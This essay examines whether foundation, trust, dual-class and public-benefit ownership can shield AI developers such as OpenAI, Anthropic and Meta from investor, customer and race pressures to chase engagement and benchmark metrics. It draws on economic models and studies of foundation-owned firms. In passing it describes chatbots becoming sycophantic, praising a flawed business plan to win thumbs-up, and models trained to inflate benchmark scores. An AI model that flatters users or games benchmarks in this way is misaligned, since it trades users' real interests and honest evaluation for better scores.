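# Whether insulated ownership can shield AI developers from competitive pressure to optimize metrics

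## Three pressures on AI developers and what insulated ownership is

Insulated ownership is any arrangement that stops ordinary investors from replacing a company's board or dictating its strategy. Five of the leading frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, have some form of it. They are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, the AI lab of Google's parent company, Alphabet; Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram; and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and now belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX.

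Anthropic's stock market listing shows how far insulated ownership can go. Its shares began trading on November 19, 2026, and buyers paid about $93.5 billion for them, according to Anthropic (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) explained in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the holders of these shares can never have more than 49.9% of the vote together, no matter how many shares exist. A separate trust picks most of the board. Outside investors could not remove a majority of the directors even if they all agreed that the company was on the wrong course.

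An AI company whose investors cannot fire the board may still tune its products to daily users, revenue and benchmark scores. Removing investors' power would end this only if companies chase these numbers solely because investors reward them for it. Others may also be pushing for the numbers, or the people in control may want them for their own reasons.

### Proxy metrics

A proxy metric is a measurable stand-in for a goal. A developer wants its chatbot to be useful, but usefulness is hard to measure, so the developer tracks engagement (daily users, session length and return visits) or the share of replies that users mark with a thumbs-up. To measure how capable its model is, it runs the model on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule. Revenue is a proxy for the value that customers get. All of these measures are reasonable to begin with. For example, people mostly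 come back to things that help them.

Optimizing a metric can lead a developer to favor replies that harm users. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to put $40,000 of savings into a food truck and pastes in a business plan that leaves out insurance and permits. One reply points out the gap, calculates that the truck would lose money in its first year, and stops there. Another praises the plan and offers to design a logo. Many people would enjoy the praise more, so they would press the thumbs-up, stay for another forty minutes and return the next day. The flattering reply would score higher on every metric the developer collects, but it would leave the user worse off by the $40,000 spent on the truck.

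Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or of their interests. It can develop without anyone at the company choosing it. If engineers keep adjusting a model toward whichever replies score better across millions of conversations, the model will pick up some flattery along with the real improvements, because the score does not separate the two. Benchmarks can mislead in a similar way. A developer that trains its model on problems resembling the test will get a higher score, but the model may be no better at the customer's work.

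### The three pressures

Capital-market pressure comes from investors and lenders. Shareholders with votes can replace directors, and even those without votes can sell their shares, which can lower the share price. A lower price reduces the value of employees' stock and makes fundraising more expensive. Alphabet, whose founders hold a majority of the votes, warned in its annual report for 2025 that it may take actions some stockholders dislike, and that this could reduce its share price. New investors and lenders can also withhold money or attach conditions to it. The decisions most exposed to this pressure are those that show up in financial reports, such as how much to spend on work that earns nothing, when to start showing advertisements, and what growth to promise.

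Customers apply product-market pressure by threatening to leave. They range from a teenager on a free app to a bank that pays by volume and can switch its software to a competitor's model. The threat is enough to change how agreeable the model is, how often it refuses requests, how fast it answers and what it costs. Customers don't need votes to apply this pressure, so a developer owned by a foundation faces it as much as any other. How far a developer can resist depends on its slack, meaning the money or market position it can give up and still stay in business. A company with large reserves can withstand losing some users to a more flattering rival, but one that needs next month's subscriptions to pay for its computing power cannot, regardless of who elects its board.

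Race pressure is the pressure to match the speed and capability of rival developers, whether or not investors or customers demand it. A developer that falls behind can lose researchers who want to work on the best models, and it can lose influence over how governments and the rest of the industry treat the technology. Some developers also fear that a less careful company will build the most powerful systems first. Race pressure mainly affects when a developer releases a model, how long it tests the model for safety before release, and how much of its computing power it leaves for safety research.

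A public mission may strengthen race pressure rather than weaken it, because a developer that believes it is the responsible one has a reason to stay in front. When OpenAI finished restructuring in October 2025, its chair wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) that the most powerful technology must reflect the world's collective interests. In the next sentence, he welcomed the new structure because it would let OpenAI "keep pushing the frontier of AI".

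One event can create more than one pressure. Suppose a rival releases a model that writes software much better than anything else on sale. Business customers begin to switch, which is product-market pressure. Revenue forecasts drop and the share price follows, which is capital-market pressure. Researchers inside the company argue for bringing the next release forward to avoid losing the lead, which is race pressure. If the board then cuts a month from safety testing, an outsider who sees only the shorter test cannot tell which pressure caused it. Insulated ownership could have helped only if the board would have decided differently without investors' influence.

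One company can also apply several pressures at once. Alongside its public offering, Anthropic sold about $26 billion of non-voting shares to seven technology companies, including Google and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD. Google therefore supplies part of Anthropic's capital while competing with it to build the strongest models.

### Four devices of insulated ownership

An industrial foundation is a nonprofit foundation that controls a company. Typically a founder or family gives it a controlling block of shares, which its board votes under a charter. The foundation has no owners, so nobody can buy it, and a takeover of the company cannot succeed without its consent. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, a study of Danish companies, reports that the form is common in Northern Europe and little known elsewhere. It found that foundation ownership was highly stable compared with other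 kinds.

The OpenAI Foundation is the nearest thing to this among AI developers, though the charity came before the company. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up its business in 2019. The foundation also holds only 26% of the shares. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that the foundation's control rests on a separate right to appoint and remove every director of the business.

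The trustees of a purpose trust look after property for an aim, rather than for named people as in an ordinary trust. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) holds a single share of a special class, which gives it the power to elect and remove a majority of the board. The share has no vote on other matters that go to stockholders generally and no claim on profits, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its listing. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. In late October 2026 the trust had four trustees and one vacant seat. The trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs.

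Dual-class shares are the most familiar device. The company issues some shares with many votes each, which the founders usually keep, and sells the public shares with fewer votes or none. Lichtenberg cited figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

Meta's numbers show how the votes pile up. On April 1, 2026, according to Meta (2026) in its annual proxy statement, the company had about 2,196 million Class A shares with one vote each and 342.4 million Class B shares with ten. Its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controlled 341.8 million of the Class B shares. The founder's part of the vote was therefore

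10 × 341.8 / (2,196 + 10 × 342.4) = 60.8%

on about 13% of all the shares, the gap that Gioino (2026), in *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes*, described. The stake could be smaller still. When one person holds all the ten-vote shares and the public holds one-vote shares, that person needs just over one eleventh of the total, or 9.1%, for a majority.

A founder's share of the votes usually shrinks when the company sells new voting shares to raise money. Selling non-voting shares avoids this. In October 2026 Meta announced a new non-voting class, and Hoffman (2026), in *Meta's new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI*, pointed out that the company could use it to raise cash or recruit AI specialists without diluting Zuckerberg's control. A committee of independent directors recommended the change. Zuckerberg's holding companies, which had about 56.1% of the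 votes, then gave shareholder approval by written consent, according to Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), the notice to the other shareholders.

The remaining device is a legal duty. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Anthropic says its charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The duty gives directors a legal basis for turning down profit to serve the stated purpose. By itself, it is the weakest protection of the four because it takes no votes away from shareholders. In a PBC with ordinary shares, investors who dislike a decision to forgo profit can elect different directors at the next meeting.

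The duty could also lead some investors to discount Anthropic's stock, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Axios also judged Anthropic's PBC status more important than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. That is hard to accept, because OpenAI's business is also a PBC and the foundation can remove its directors, a power the duty alone doesn't give anyone.

### Insulation and purpose

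These devices can insulate the people in control from investors and set the purpose those people ought to serve. A company can have either without the other. One whose founder holds ten-vote shares has insulation but no binding purpose, while a PBC with ordinary shares has a purpose but hardly any insulation. Here, a mission-governed developer is one whose controlling body has a legal obligation to a public purpose as well as, or ahead of, profit.

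Insulation gives the controllers' own wishes more weight, and those wishes may well include growth in proxy metrics such as users and revenue. Meta provides some evidence of this, though it is limited. Outside investors cannot outvote Zuckerberg, the company's founder, yet Meta names revenue as the one financial measure that links its executives' pay to the company's performance. However, the bonus plan gives revenue no fixed weight, and Zuckerberg takes a salary of $1 and no bonus.

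Controllers can also have their own money at stake. Anthropic's seven co-founders each own about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price of $83, although each has pledged to give away 80% of their holding. The OpenAI Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025. Taylor presented this link as a benefit, since the foundation can spend more on its charitable work when the company does better, but it also gives the foundation a reason to care about growth. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, noted that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and said "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The LTBT's trustees are meant to be free of that temptation, but their selection is a weak point because the founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs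 a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

A formal right may also be hard to use. In November 2023, for example, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned four days later.

The table is current as of early December 2026. The xAI entry depends on its parent, SpaceX. SpaceX acquired xAI on February 2, 2026, and Musk's shares, which carry ten votes each, elect a majority of SpaceX's board, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026). The figure for Musk's votes comes from AFP's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026), published just before SpaceX's listing in June.

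| Developer | Who controls it | Does a mission bind the controller? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and removes all directors | Yes |
| Anthropic | The LTBT, which elects four of seven directors; the co-founders, with 50.1% of the general vote, elect the other three | Yes for the trust; the PBC duty covers the founders as directors, not as voters |
| Google DeepMind | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with about 52.7% of Alphabet's votes at the end of 2025 | No |
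| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 61% of the votes | No |
| xAI | Elon Musk, with more than 82% of SpaceX's votes | No |

"No" in the last column means the law leaves the controller free to choose the company's aims. Page, Brin, Zuckerberg or Musk could put safety ahead of growth, and outside shareholders would struggle to stop them. They would be just as free to put growth first, or to change their minds later.

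## What economic theory predicts about ownership and competition

A controller who is free to put safety ahead of growth may still find it too expensive. In theory, the right owner can remove most investor pressure, as long as the company doesn't need new money from investors. Pressure from customers and rivals is harder to remove, because their choices don't depend on who elects the board.

### Investors who infer value from earnings

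Managers may harm their company to raise its share price even when investors know they are doing it. Stein's *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989) models how this can happen. In the model, a company's earnings have a lasting part, which drifts over time, and a temporary part, which is noise. Investors see only the total, so they treat a good year as a partial sign of more to come. Managers can raise this year's earnings at the expense of next year's, for example by spending less on looking after clients, and investors cannot tell the extra earnings from a real improvement. Each additional dollar raised this way costs more in future earnings than the last.

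Managers who cared only about long-run value would never give up more than 1 + r dollars next year for a dollar today, where r is the discount rate. Stein's managers also care about the current share price, with a weight π between 0 and 1. They keep borrowing until the last dollar costs

(1 + r) / (1 − π) × (1 + πα / r)

dollars next year. Here α measures how far investors raise their forecast of future earnings when current earnings rise by a dollar. With r = 10%, π = 0.1 and α = 0.5, the result is $1.83. These managers would sacrifice $1.83 of next year's earnings to report one more dollar now, although paying anything above $1.10 makes the company worse off.

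Investors in the model expect managers to inflate the reported figures, so they subtract the usual amount. If managers stopped inflating the figures, investors would still subtract that amount and would undervalue the company. Stein compared this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would prefer honest figures but managers gain nothing by being honest alone.

Ownership matters because it affects π. A controller who will never sell, can't be bought out and doesn't need to issue new shares has no reason to care about today's price. π is then zero, and managers who share that indifference stop at $1.10. A foundation whose charter obliges it to keep the company comes close to this. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* adds that such owners can keep promises that aren't written into any contract. For example, they can keep staff on when layoffs would raise profits, because they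 will still be there to face the consequences of breaking their word. A developer's assurance that it won't exploit its users' trust is a promise of the same kind.

Protection from a takeover doesn't guarantee a low π, because a company without enough cash to fund its own investments must sell new stock, and managers who expect to sell stock want a high price for it. Stein therefore treated financial slack as a substitute for takeover defenses. An insulated developer that has to keep raising money lacks this slack.

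Stein's model can apply even to AI developers that lose money. Stein accepted that current earnings reveal little about a start-up whose product doesn't exist yet, so α is low and managers gain little by inflating earnings. But investors must then judge the company by other measures. Aghion and Stein (2008) studied companies that must choose between growth and profit margins while the stock market shifts its emphasis from one to the other. If investors judge a developer by its number of users or its revenue growth, the same reasoning predicts that managers will inflate those numbers instead.

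Michael Jensen, whose work Stein was answering, defended pressure from investors. He saw takeover threats and tight cash as discipline for managers who would otherwise spend on projects that suit themselves. Stein granted that managers' freedom has costs as well as benefits. An insulated controller could use that freedom to fund safety research, or to waste money with nobody to object. Outsiders may not be able to tell which is happening from the accounts, since managers in Stein's model cut the spending that outsiders cannot identify and spare visible items such as new factories.

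### Rewards an insulated owner can still set

An owner who ignores the share price still has to decide what to pay employees for. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) opens with a dispute over whether to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

In Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model, a worker divides effort between a task with measurable results and one without. The two tasks are equally tiring, and the worker is willing to do some work without a bonus. Once the employer pays for measured results, time on the unmeasured task earns no bonus, so the worker moves all effort to the measured one. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus. This can hold even when the measure is good.

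A chatbot company can count daily users but not good advice. A bonus for daily users would draw a product team's effort away from the quality of advice under any owner, because the employer chooses the bonus. Founder-controlled Meta, for instance, links executives' pay to revenue. But insulation makes it easier for an owner to drop such rewards, since outside shareholders cannot force the board to restore them.

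Holmstrom and Milgrom also proposed giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one employee, with strong rewards, and the rest to another, with weaker rewards. A developer could apply this by paying its safety testers a fixed salary and giving them no growth targets. It is harder to separate the tasks within the product, because a single reply both advises users and affects whether they return.

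### Customers and the survival of restrained companies

Markets select companies according to whether they make money, whatever their managers intended, and customers can put a company out of business without knowing who owns it. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, illustrated this selection by imagining thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random. Only one road has gas stations, so before long the only cars still moving are on that road, although none of the drivers planned it.

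A developer that refuses to make its chatbot flattering may therefore lose market share, whatever its owner's reasons. Suppose its user base grows by 10% a year while that of a rival with a flattering chatbot grows by 30%. If they start level, after five years the restrained developer has only about 30% of their combined users. Most users now talk to the flattering chatbot, although neither company has changed its policy. Alchian made a similar point about wages. Even if no company adjusts its workforce when wages rise, those that rely heavily on labor are more likely to fail, so the average surviving company uses less labor.

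Alchian's test for survival was "positive profits, not maximum profits", and he compared companies with their actual competitors, not with perfect ones. A company that could make $7 billion but makes $5 billion passes this test, and its owner can decide what to do with the slack. The argument is often put more strongly, as in Econlib's short biography *Armen A. Alchian*, which describes the survivors as companies that came close to maximizing their profits. That version would leave almost no room for restraint.

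Slack can come from market power, when customers have no good alternative, or from loyal customers who dislike switching. An owner who takes no dividends can also build up reserves in good years. A reputation for restraint may help by attracting customers who prefer a careful company, so that restraint costs less in the first place. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that Anthropic rose to the top of Apple's App Store download charts in the days after it stood up to the Pentagon. This hints that some people reward such behavior, but downloads are free, and a few days of them are little evidence of what businesses will pay for over several years.

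A company can also lose its slack without changing anything itself. If someone moves the gas stations in Alchian's example, drivers who were doing well will run out of fuel on the road they have always used. An AI developer can likewise lose its slack when a rival releases a better or cheaper model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2025) that his company was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made this harder. He has an interest in presenting that work as a sacrifice, but his remark fits the selection argument.

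Alchian also expected companies to imitate whatever successful rivals appear to have in common, because nobody knows for certain what works. An insulated developer could therefore copy a rival's engagement features even if no investor or customer asked for them.

### The race to build the strongest model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ. It chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow the team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

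A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival winning. At e = 0, the team doesn't care who wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes e = 0.4 as meaning that a rival's win is 40% as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The extra risk of disaster only matters if the team wins, which happens one time in n, so the expected cost is ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

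s = μ / (en)

or complete safety if μ is at least en. With five teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, every team chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving everyone's enmity lowers it to 60%, and at e = 0.2 it is zero.

A higher μ also reduces the risk, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. Adding teams usually increases the risk, and so does information about the teams' capabilities. The race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself.

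Enmity is the parameter that an owner can change. A controller who wants powerful AI to benefit everyone, no matter who builds it, has low enmity, but one who expects rivals to build it carelessly may have more enmity than an ordinary investor. Removing investors removes only the part of enmity that comes from the investors' lost profits.

An owner cannot change a rival developer's enmity, which may matter more than that of the developer it owns. Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity, e, but the model can also be worked through with two teams that differ. Suppose each knows the other's capability and one leads by 0.2. To overtake, the follower must choose a safety level just over 0.2 below the leader's level, s. Overtaking would give the follower a payoff of about s − 0.2, while letting the leader win would give it (1 − e)s. A follower with e = 1 therefore overtakes whenever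 s is above 0.2, so the leader can stay in front only by cutting its own safety to 0.2, however little it would mind losing. If the follower is instead the mission-governed developer and has e = 0.2, it never overtakes, and the leader can be completely safe without losing its lead.

The leader could also keep complete safety and accept defeat. A follower with e = 1 would then win with a safety level just under 0.8, so the chance of disaster would be about 20% instead of 80%. But this would not last without a binding commitment, because once the follower had settled at that level, the leader could retake first place with a tiny cut to its own safety, and the follower would respond. A legal duty that stopped the leader from cutting safety could preserve the outcome. It would help less with three teams, because the other two would still be racing each other.

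Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimated how little one company's restraint might achieve in a model with three developers. In the main scenario, each developer spends half of its computing power on making its models more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one cuts that share almost to zero, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. A rule holding all three to the same low share would lower it to 6%, so the lone developer achieves 27% of the reduction that the common rule would. These figures illustrate a scenario rather than forecast an outcome, since Gan took the 75% from another group's worked example.

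Most of the racing in this scenario comes from a commercial prize that developers are more likely to win if they arrive early. If arriving early gave no advantage, all three would cut their research sharply, and the chance of catastrophe would be 12% even without a common rule. The same would happen if every owner were indifferent to the prize, but a foundation can ensure that indifference only at the company it controls.

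*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a compatible result for two companies that can race, slow down or pause while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The companies can sustain a slower pace more easily if they count the harm to society as their own loss, which a public mission could lead them to do. When the danger is low, though, companies that start out tied have no stable way to keep to a slower pace together permanently.

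People also respond to rivals when no company or investor is involved. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved them one step forward, while unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff, but with a growing risk of a personal setback. Participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and also when they were behind. Their separately measured willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The evidence is tentative because the preregistered effects did not appear and the researchers found these patterns in later analysis. The players also risked only their own payoffs and had no public mission to weigh against winning.

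### The "race to the top"

Anthropic has argued that competition can also improve safety. If a leading developer shows that a careful company can succeed, and makes safety a reason to buy its products, its rivals will have to become safer to keep up. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, an essay on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI and rationality, describes this as core to the company's mission.

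In Armstrong and colleagues' model, precautions always lower a team's score. Proponents of the race-to-the-top argument reject that assumption. If enough customers choose the safer product, precautions can raise the score. A single developer can then influence its rivals' choices, which its owner cannot change directly.

This should work best for faults that customers notice. According to the essay, users complain when a model is unreliable or untrustworthy, and developers hurry to fix it. But customers cannot see whether a developer skipped a month of testing for dangerous abilities, and most of the harm from an accident might fall on people who never used the product. The essay also argues that pressure to become safer doesn't make every developer safe enough, and notes that Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic's. It adds that Anthropic has not presented the race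 to the top as sufficient.

The strategy also depends on staying near the front of AI development, since rivals have little reason to copy a company that has fallen behind. That limits how much a developer can slow down for safety on its own. In September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", meaning slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up.

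### When restraint needs outside money

A hypothetical example shows how a race can give investors a say in a decision that the owner would otherwise make alone. A foundation controls a developer that earns $20 billion a year and spends $15 billion, which for simplicity all goes to computing power. A more flattering chatbot would raise earnings to $22 billion, but the foundation has ruled it out. This restraint costs $2 billion a year and still leaves a $5 billion surplus, so nobody outside the company has to agree to it.

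Then a rival releases a much stronger model. Matching it would raise the developer's compute bill to $30 billion, while its revenue stays at $20 billion. The table also includes a bill of $21 billion to show where the developer's position changes. All figures are in billions of dollars a year.

| Compute bill | Surplus or gap with restraint | Surplus or gap without restraint |
| --- | --- | --- |
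| 15 | +5 | +7 |
| 21 | −1 | +1 |
| 30 | −10 | −8 |

While the bill is below $20 billion, the foundation alone decides whether the developer exercises restraint. Between $20 billion and $22 billion, the developer needs outside money only because of its restraint, so it could fund itself by dropping that restraint. Above $22 billion, it needs outside money either way, and funders can require a change of policy in return.

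To buy $30 billion of computing power, the developer must raise $10 billion. The foundation still appoints every director, and the new investors may have no votes. But they might provide only $8 billion unless the chatbot becomes more flattering. The board could agree, or it could buy only $28 billion of computing power and risk falling behind. Investors who believe that restraint builds customer loyalty might provide the full $10 billion without conditions. The developer could then keep the chatbot as it is, but that would depend on the investors' opinion as well as the foundation's.

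Savings would delay the problem. With $40 billion in reserve, the developer could cover the gap for four years with restraint or five without it. If the developer instead sells shares and expects to sell more the next year, the foundation again has a reason to care about the share price, and therefore about the metrics investors use to judge the company.

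## What studies of foundation-owned and founder-controlled companies found

Companies owned by foundations tend to borrow less than other companies and keep the same owner for longer. Most of the evidence comes from Denmark and Germany, where such companies are common enough to study statistically. Researchers have learned a good deal from it about patience and financial caution, but very little about whether an insulated owner will refuse to optimize a metric when doing so harms customers.

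### Stability and debt in Danish companies

Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, compared 394 Danish companies under foundation control with about 50,000 other limited companies, using data from 2003 to 2012. They left out financial firms. The foundation-owned companies averaged 817 employees and the others 38, so the researchers repeated each comparison with large companies only. They also compared the foundation-owned companies with family firms, defined as companies in which a family held at least 5%.

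The table's two middle columns show simple averages. The last two show the gap that remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as size, profitability and industry.

| Measure | Foundation-owned | Other companies | Adjusted gap, all companies | Adjusted gap, family firms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variation in the largest owner's stake, in percentage points | 11.55 | 14.95 | −3.5 | −2.6 |
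| Managers leaving per year | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Equity as a share of assets | 52% | 42% | +11 points | +6 points |
| Long-termism index, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.46 | +0.012 | +0.010 |

The largest owner's stake changed less in foundation-owned companies than in other companies, including family firms, which is unsurprising given what foundations' charters require. Foundation-owned companies also financed more of their assets with equity, the owners' money, and less with debt.

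Foundations seem to be patient with managers mainly while the company is making money. In the raw figures, more managers left foundation-owned companies because these companies had more managers. Adjusted for this, about 0.07 fewer managers left each year than at other companies. After a year of losses, however, managers left foundation-owned companies slightly more often than other companies (−0.070 + 0.086 = +0.016 a year), and clearly more often than family firms (+0.074). The data don't separate dismissals from resignations, but Thomsen and colleagues suggest that family owners find it hard to replace themselves or their relatives.

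The long-termism index comes closest to measuring how the companies were run. It ranks them on nine items from their accounts covering investment, employees and financing, such as whether a company reports research spending, whether it cut staff and how much of its debt is long-term. The adjusted gap of 0.012 is only about a tenth of the index's standard deviation, which measures how much companies typically differ.

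Most of that small gap came from financing. The companies did not clearly differ in how they treated employees. Foundation-owned companies scored higher on investment than companies in general, about the same as family firms, and lower than other large companies. The study is therefore good evidence that foundations keep a company's finances safe, but weak evidence that they make it invest more patiently.

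Foundation-owned companies also survived longer. The researchers estimated that they had a 30% chance of lasting beyond 40 years, against 10% for other companies. Part of this gap is misleading, because a founder may set up the foundation some 30 years after starting the company, so companies that failed young never had the chance to become foundation-owned. But the gap remains among older companies. Of the companies that reached age 30, 30% of the foundation-owned ones had disappeared by age 60, compared with 80% of the others.

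### Profits and slower growth

Economists long expected foundations to run companies badly, because their board members don't get richer when profits rise and outsiders can't remove them. Thomsen (2018), in *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, reviewed the international evidence and concluded that foundation-owned companies perform about as well as other companies. In Denmark between 2000 and 2012, large foundation-owned companies earned higher returns on their assets than other large companies, while small ones earned lower returns than other small companies.

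In *Foundation owned firms*, Draheim and Franke (2017) matched 164 German foundation-owned companies with 757 others of similar size in the same industries. The median return on assets was 6.7% at the foundation-owned companies and 7.5% at the others. The foundation-owned companies also took less risk, and by one measure their return per unit of risk was almost the same. Draheim and Franke concluded that foundation ownership slightly weakens financial performance.

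Schröder and Thomsen (2025), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, found that listed foundation-owned companies had higher profitability and market values than similar listed companies. Their main sample covered 2001 to 2020 and included 97 foundation-owned companies. They call foundation ownership competitive rather than superior. Several foundations that own companies funded the research, including those behind the brewer Carlsberg and the drugmaker Novo Nordisk, so an independent replication would be useful.

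In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies performed better financially where the foundation and the company were governed more separately, for instance with little overlap between their boards. They argue that this distance leads the foundation's board, which has no profit motive, to look at the company much as a profit-seeking outside owner would.

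This finding is reassuring about waste but less encouraging for anyone hoping that a foundation will give up profit to protect users, because the boards that perform best may be those that think most like investors. The OpenAI Foundation's board overlaps with the company's, so on this theory it should watch profits less closely. That could leave more room for the mission or simply mean weaker oversight.

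Foundation-owned companies fall behind most clearly in growth. Those in Denmark grew by 4.8% a year from 2000 to 2012, according to Thomsen, while other companies grew by 6.7%. At those rates, a foundation-owned company would have grown by 76% over the 12 years, while another company would have more than doubled in size. In *Foundation ownership and firm growth*, Block and Fathollahi (2022) found a similar pattern in 204 matched pairs of companies from Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Sales at the foundation-owned companies grew by 2.33% less a year, and the gap was widest among the fastest-growing companies. Employee numbers grew at about the same rate in both groups.

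Block and Fathollahi attribute the slower growth to caution, because very fast growth can use up a company's cash and overwhelm its managers. A shortage of capital could also explain it. A foundation that wants to keep control can sell only a limited number of voting shares, and Thomsen reports that large investors have refused to buy new low-vote shares from foundation-owned companies in recent decades. In interviews cited by Draheim and Franke, 95% of managers at German foundation-owned companies described the limits on raising new equity as a problem, though only 24% considered them a strong disadvantage.

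A shortage of capital can even make a company look well run. Thomsen and Hansmann (2013) pointed out in *The Performance of Foundation-Owned Companies* that a company with little money will choose only its most profitable projects, which raises its average return. Suppose five projects cost $1 billion each and would return 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%. A company with $5 billion takes all five and earns $1 billion, an average of 20%. A company with $2 billion takes the best two and earns $550 million, an average of 27.5%. Its average return is higher, but it has passed up $450 million of profit. An AI developer in that position might report healthy margins while falling behind its competitors in building stronger models.

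### Private companies and founders' votes

Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2015), in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, compared private American companies with listed ones of similar size in the same industries. The private companies invested more and responded more strongly to changes in investment opportunities. The difference was largest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news. Stein's model predicts this, since managers gain most from inflating earnings when share prices react strongly to them.

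This is stronger evidence that investors affect decisions than anything in the Danish data. But those decisions are about how much to invest, and companies that invest more don't necessarily show more restraint. A developer freed from pressure over quarterly earnings might build more data centers and compete harder.

Studies that look only at foundation-owned companies reach different conclusions about the effects of stock-market listing. Schröder and Thomsen found that unlisted ones invested more and were more profitable than listed ones, and suggested that outside shareholders' demand for short-term earnings might weaken the foundation's commitment. An earlier comparison in Thomsen's review found that listed foundation-owned companies outperformed other listed companies, while unlisted ones underperformed. Draheim and Franke also found signs that listing and foundation ownership offset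 each other's weaknesses. These findings are not a firm basis for predicting how Anthropic's listing will affect its conduct.

Founders with extra votes are a different case, because they usually own a large stake. *Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) studied American companies with dual-class shares and separated insiders' votes from their claim on profits. Companies were worth more when insiders had a larger claim on profits, and less when insiders had more votes. The paper also tried to correct for founders choosing the share structure, which left the estimates similar but less certain.

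Zuckerberg holds a much larger share of Meta's votes than of its stock, a kind of gap that was associated with lower company value. But a low value is hard to interpret, because investors would mark down a company whether its founder wasted money or gave up revenue to protect teenagers. Neither the share price nor the founder's share of the votes is enough to tell which of these happened.

### Founders' choices and missing failures

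Founders who run cautious businesses and want them to last are more likely to hand them to a foundation, so the caution may have come before the foundation ownership. One study in Thomsen's review gets closer to cause and effect by comparing companies that switched to foundation ownership with similar companies that didn't. It found that the switch had no significant effect on financial performance. This fits the idea that foundations preserve the companies they receive more than they change them, although the study did not look at how companies treated their customers.

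Draheim and Franke's sample also leaves out bankrupt companies. They argue that including them would make foundation-owned companies look better, because ordinary companies fail more often. But if mission-governed AI developers that exercised restraint ran out of money and closed, a later study of only the survivors would make restraint look financially sustainable.

Insulated ownership has also had bad results. Foundations control much of Italy's banking system, and local politicians dominate many of their boards. Thomsen reports that banks owned by these foundations had more bad loans and less core capital. In the Netherlands, where companies often use foundations to block takeovers, a foundation under management's influence held 63% of the votes in the retailer Ahold, which had an accounting scandal. These foundations kept outside shareholders from taking control but failed to choose good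 people and oversee them.

The larger problem is that these outcomes don't measure whether a company resists pressure to optimize metrics. A casino company could have the same owner for a century, no debt and little management turnover, and still design slot machines to keep people playing. It would do well on most of the measures in the Danish study. A direct test would compare how companies with different types of owners respond when a product change raises usage but hurts users.

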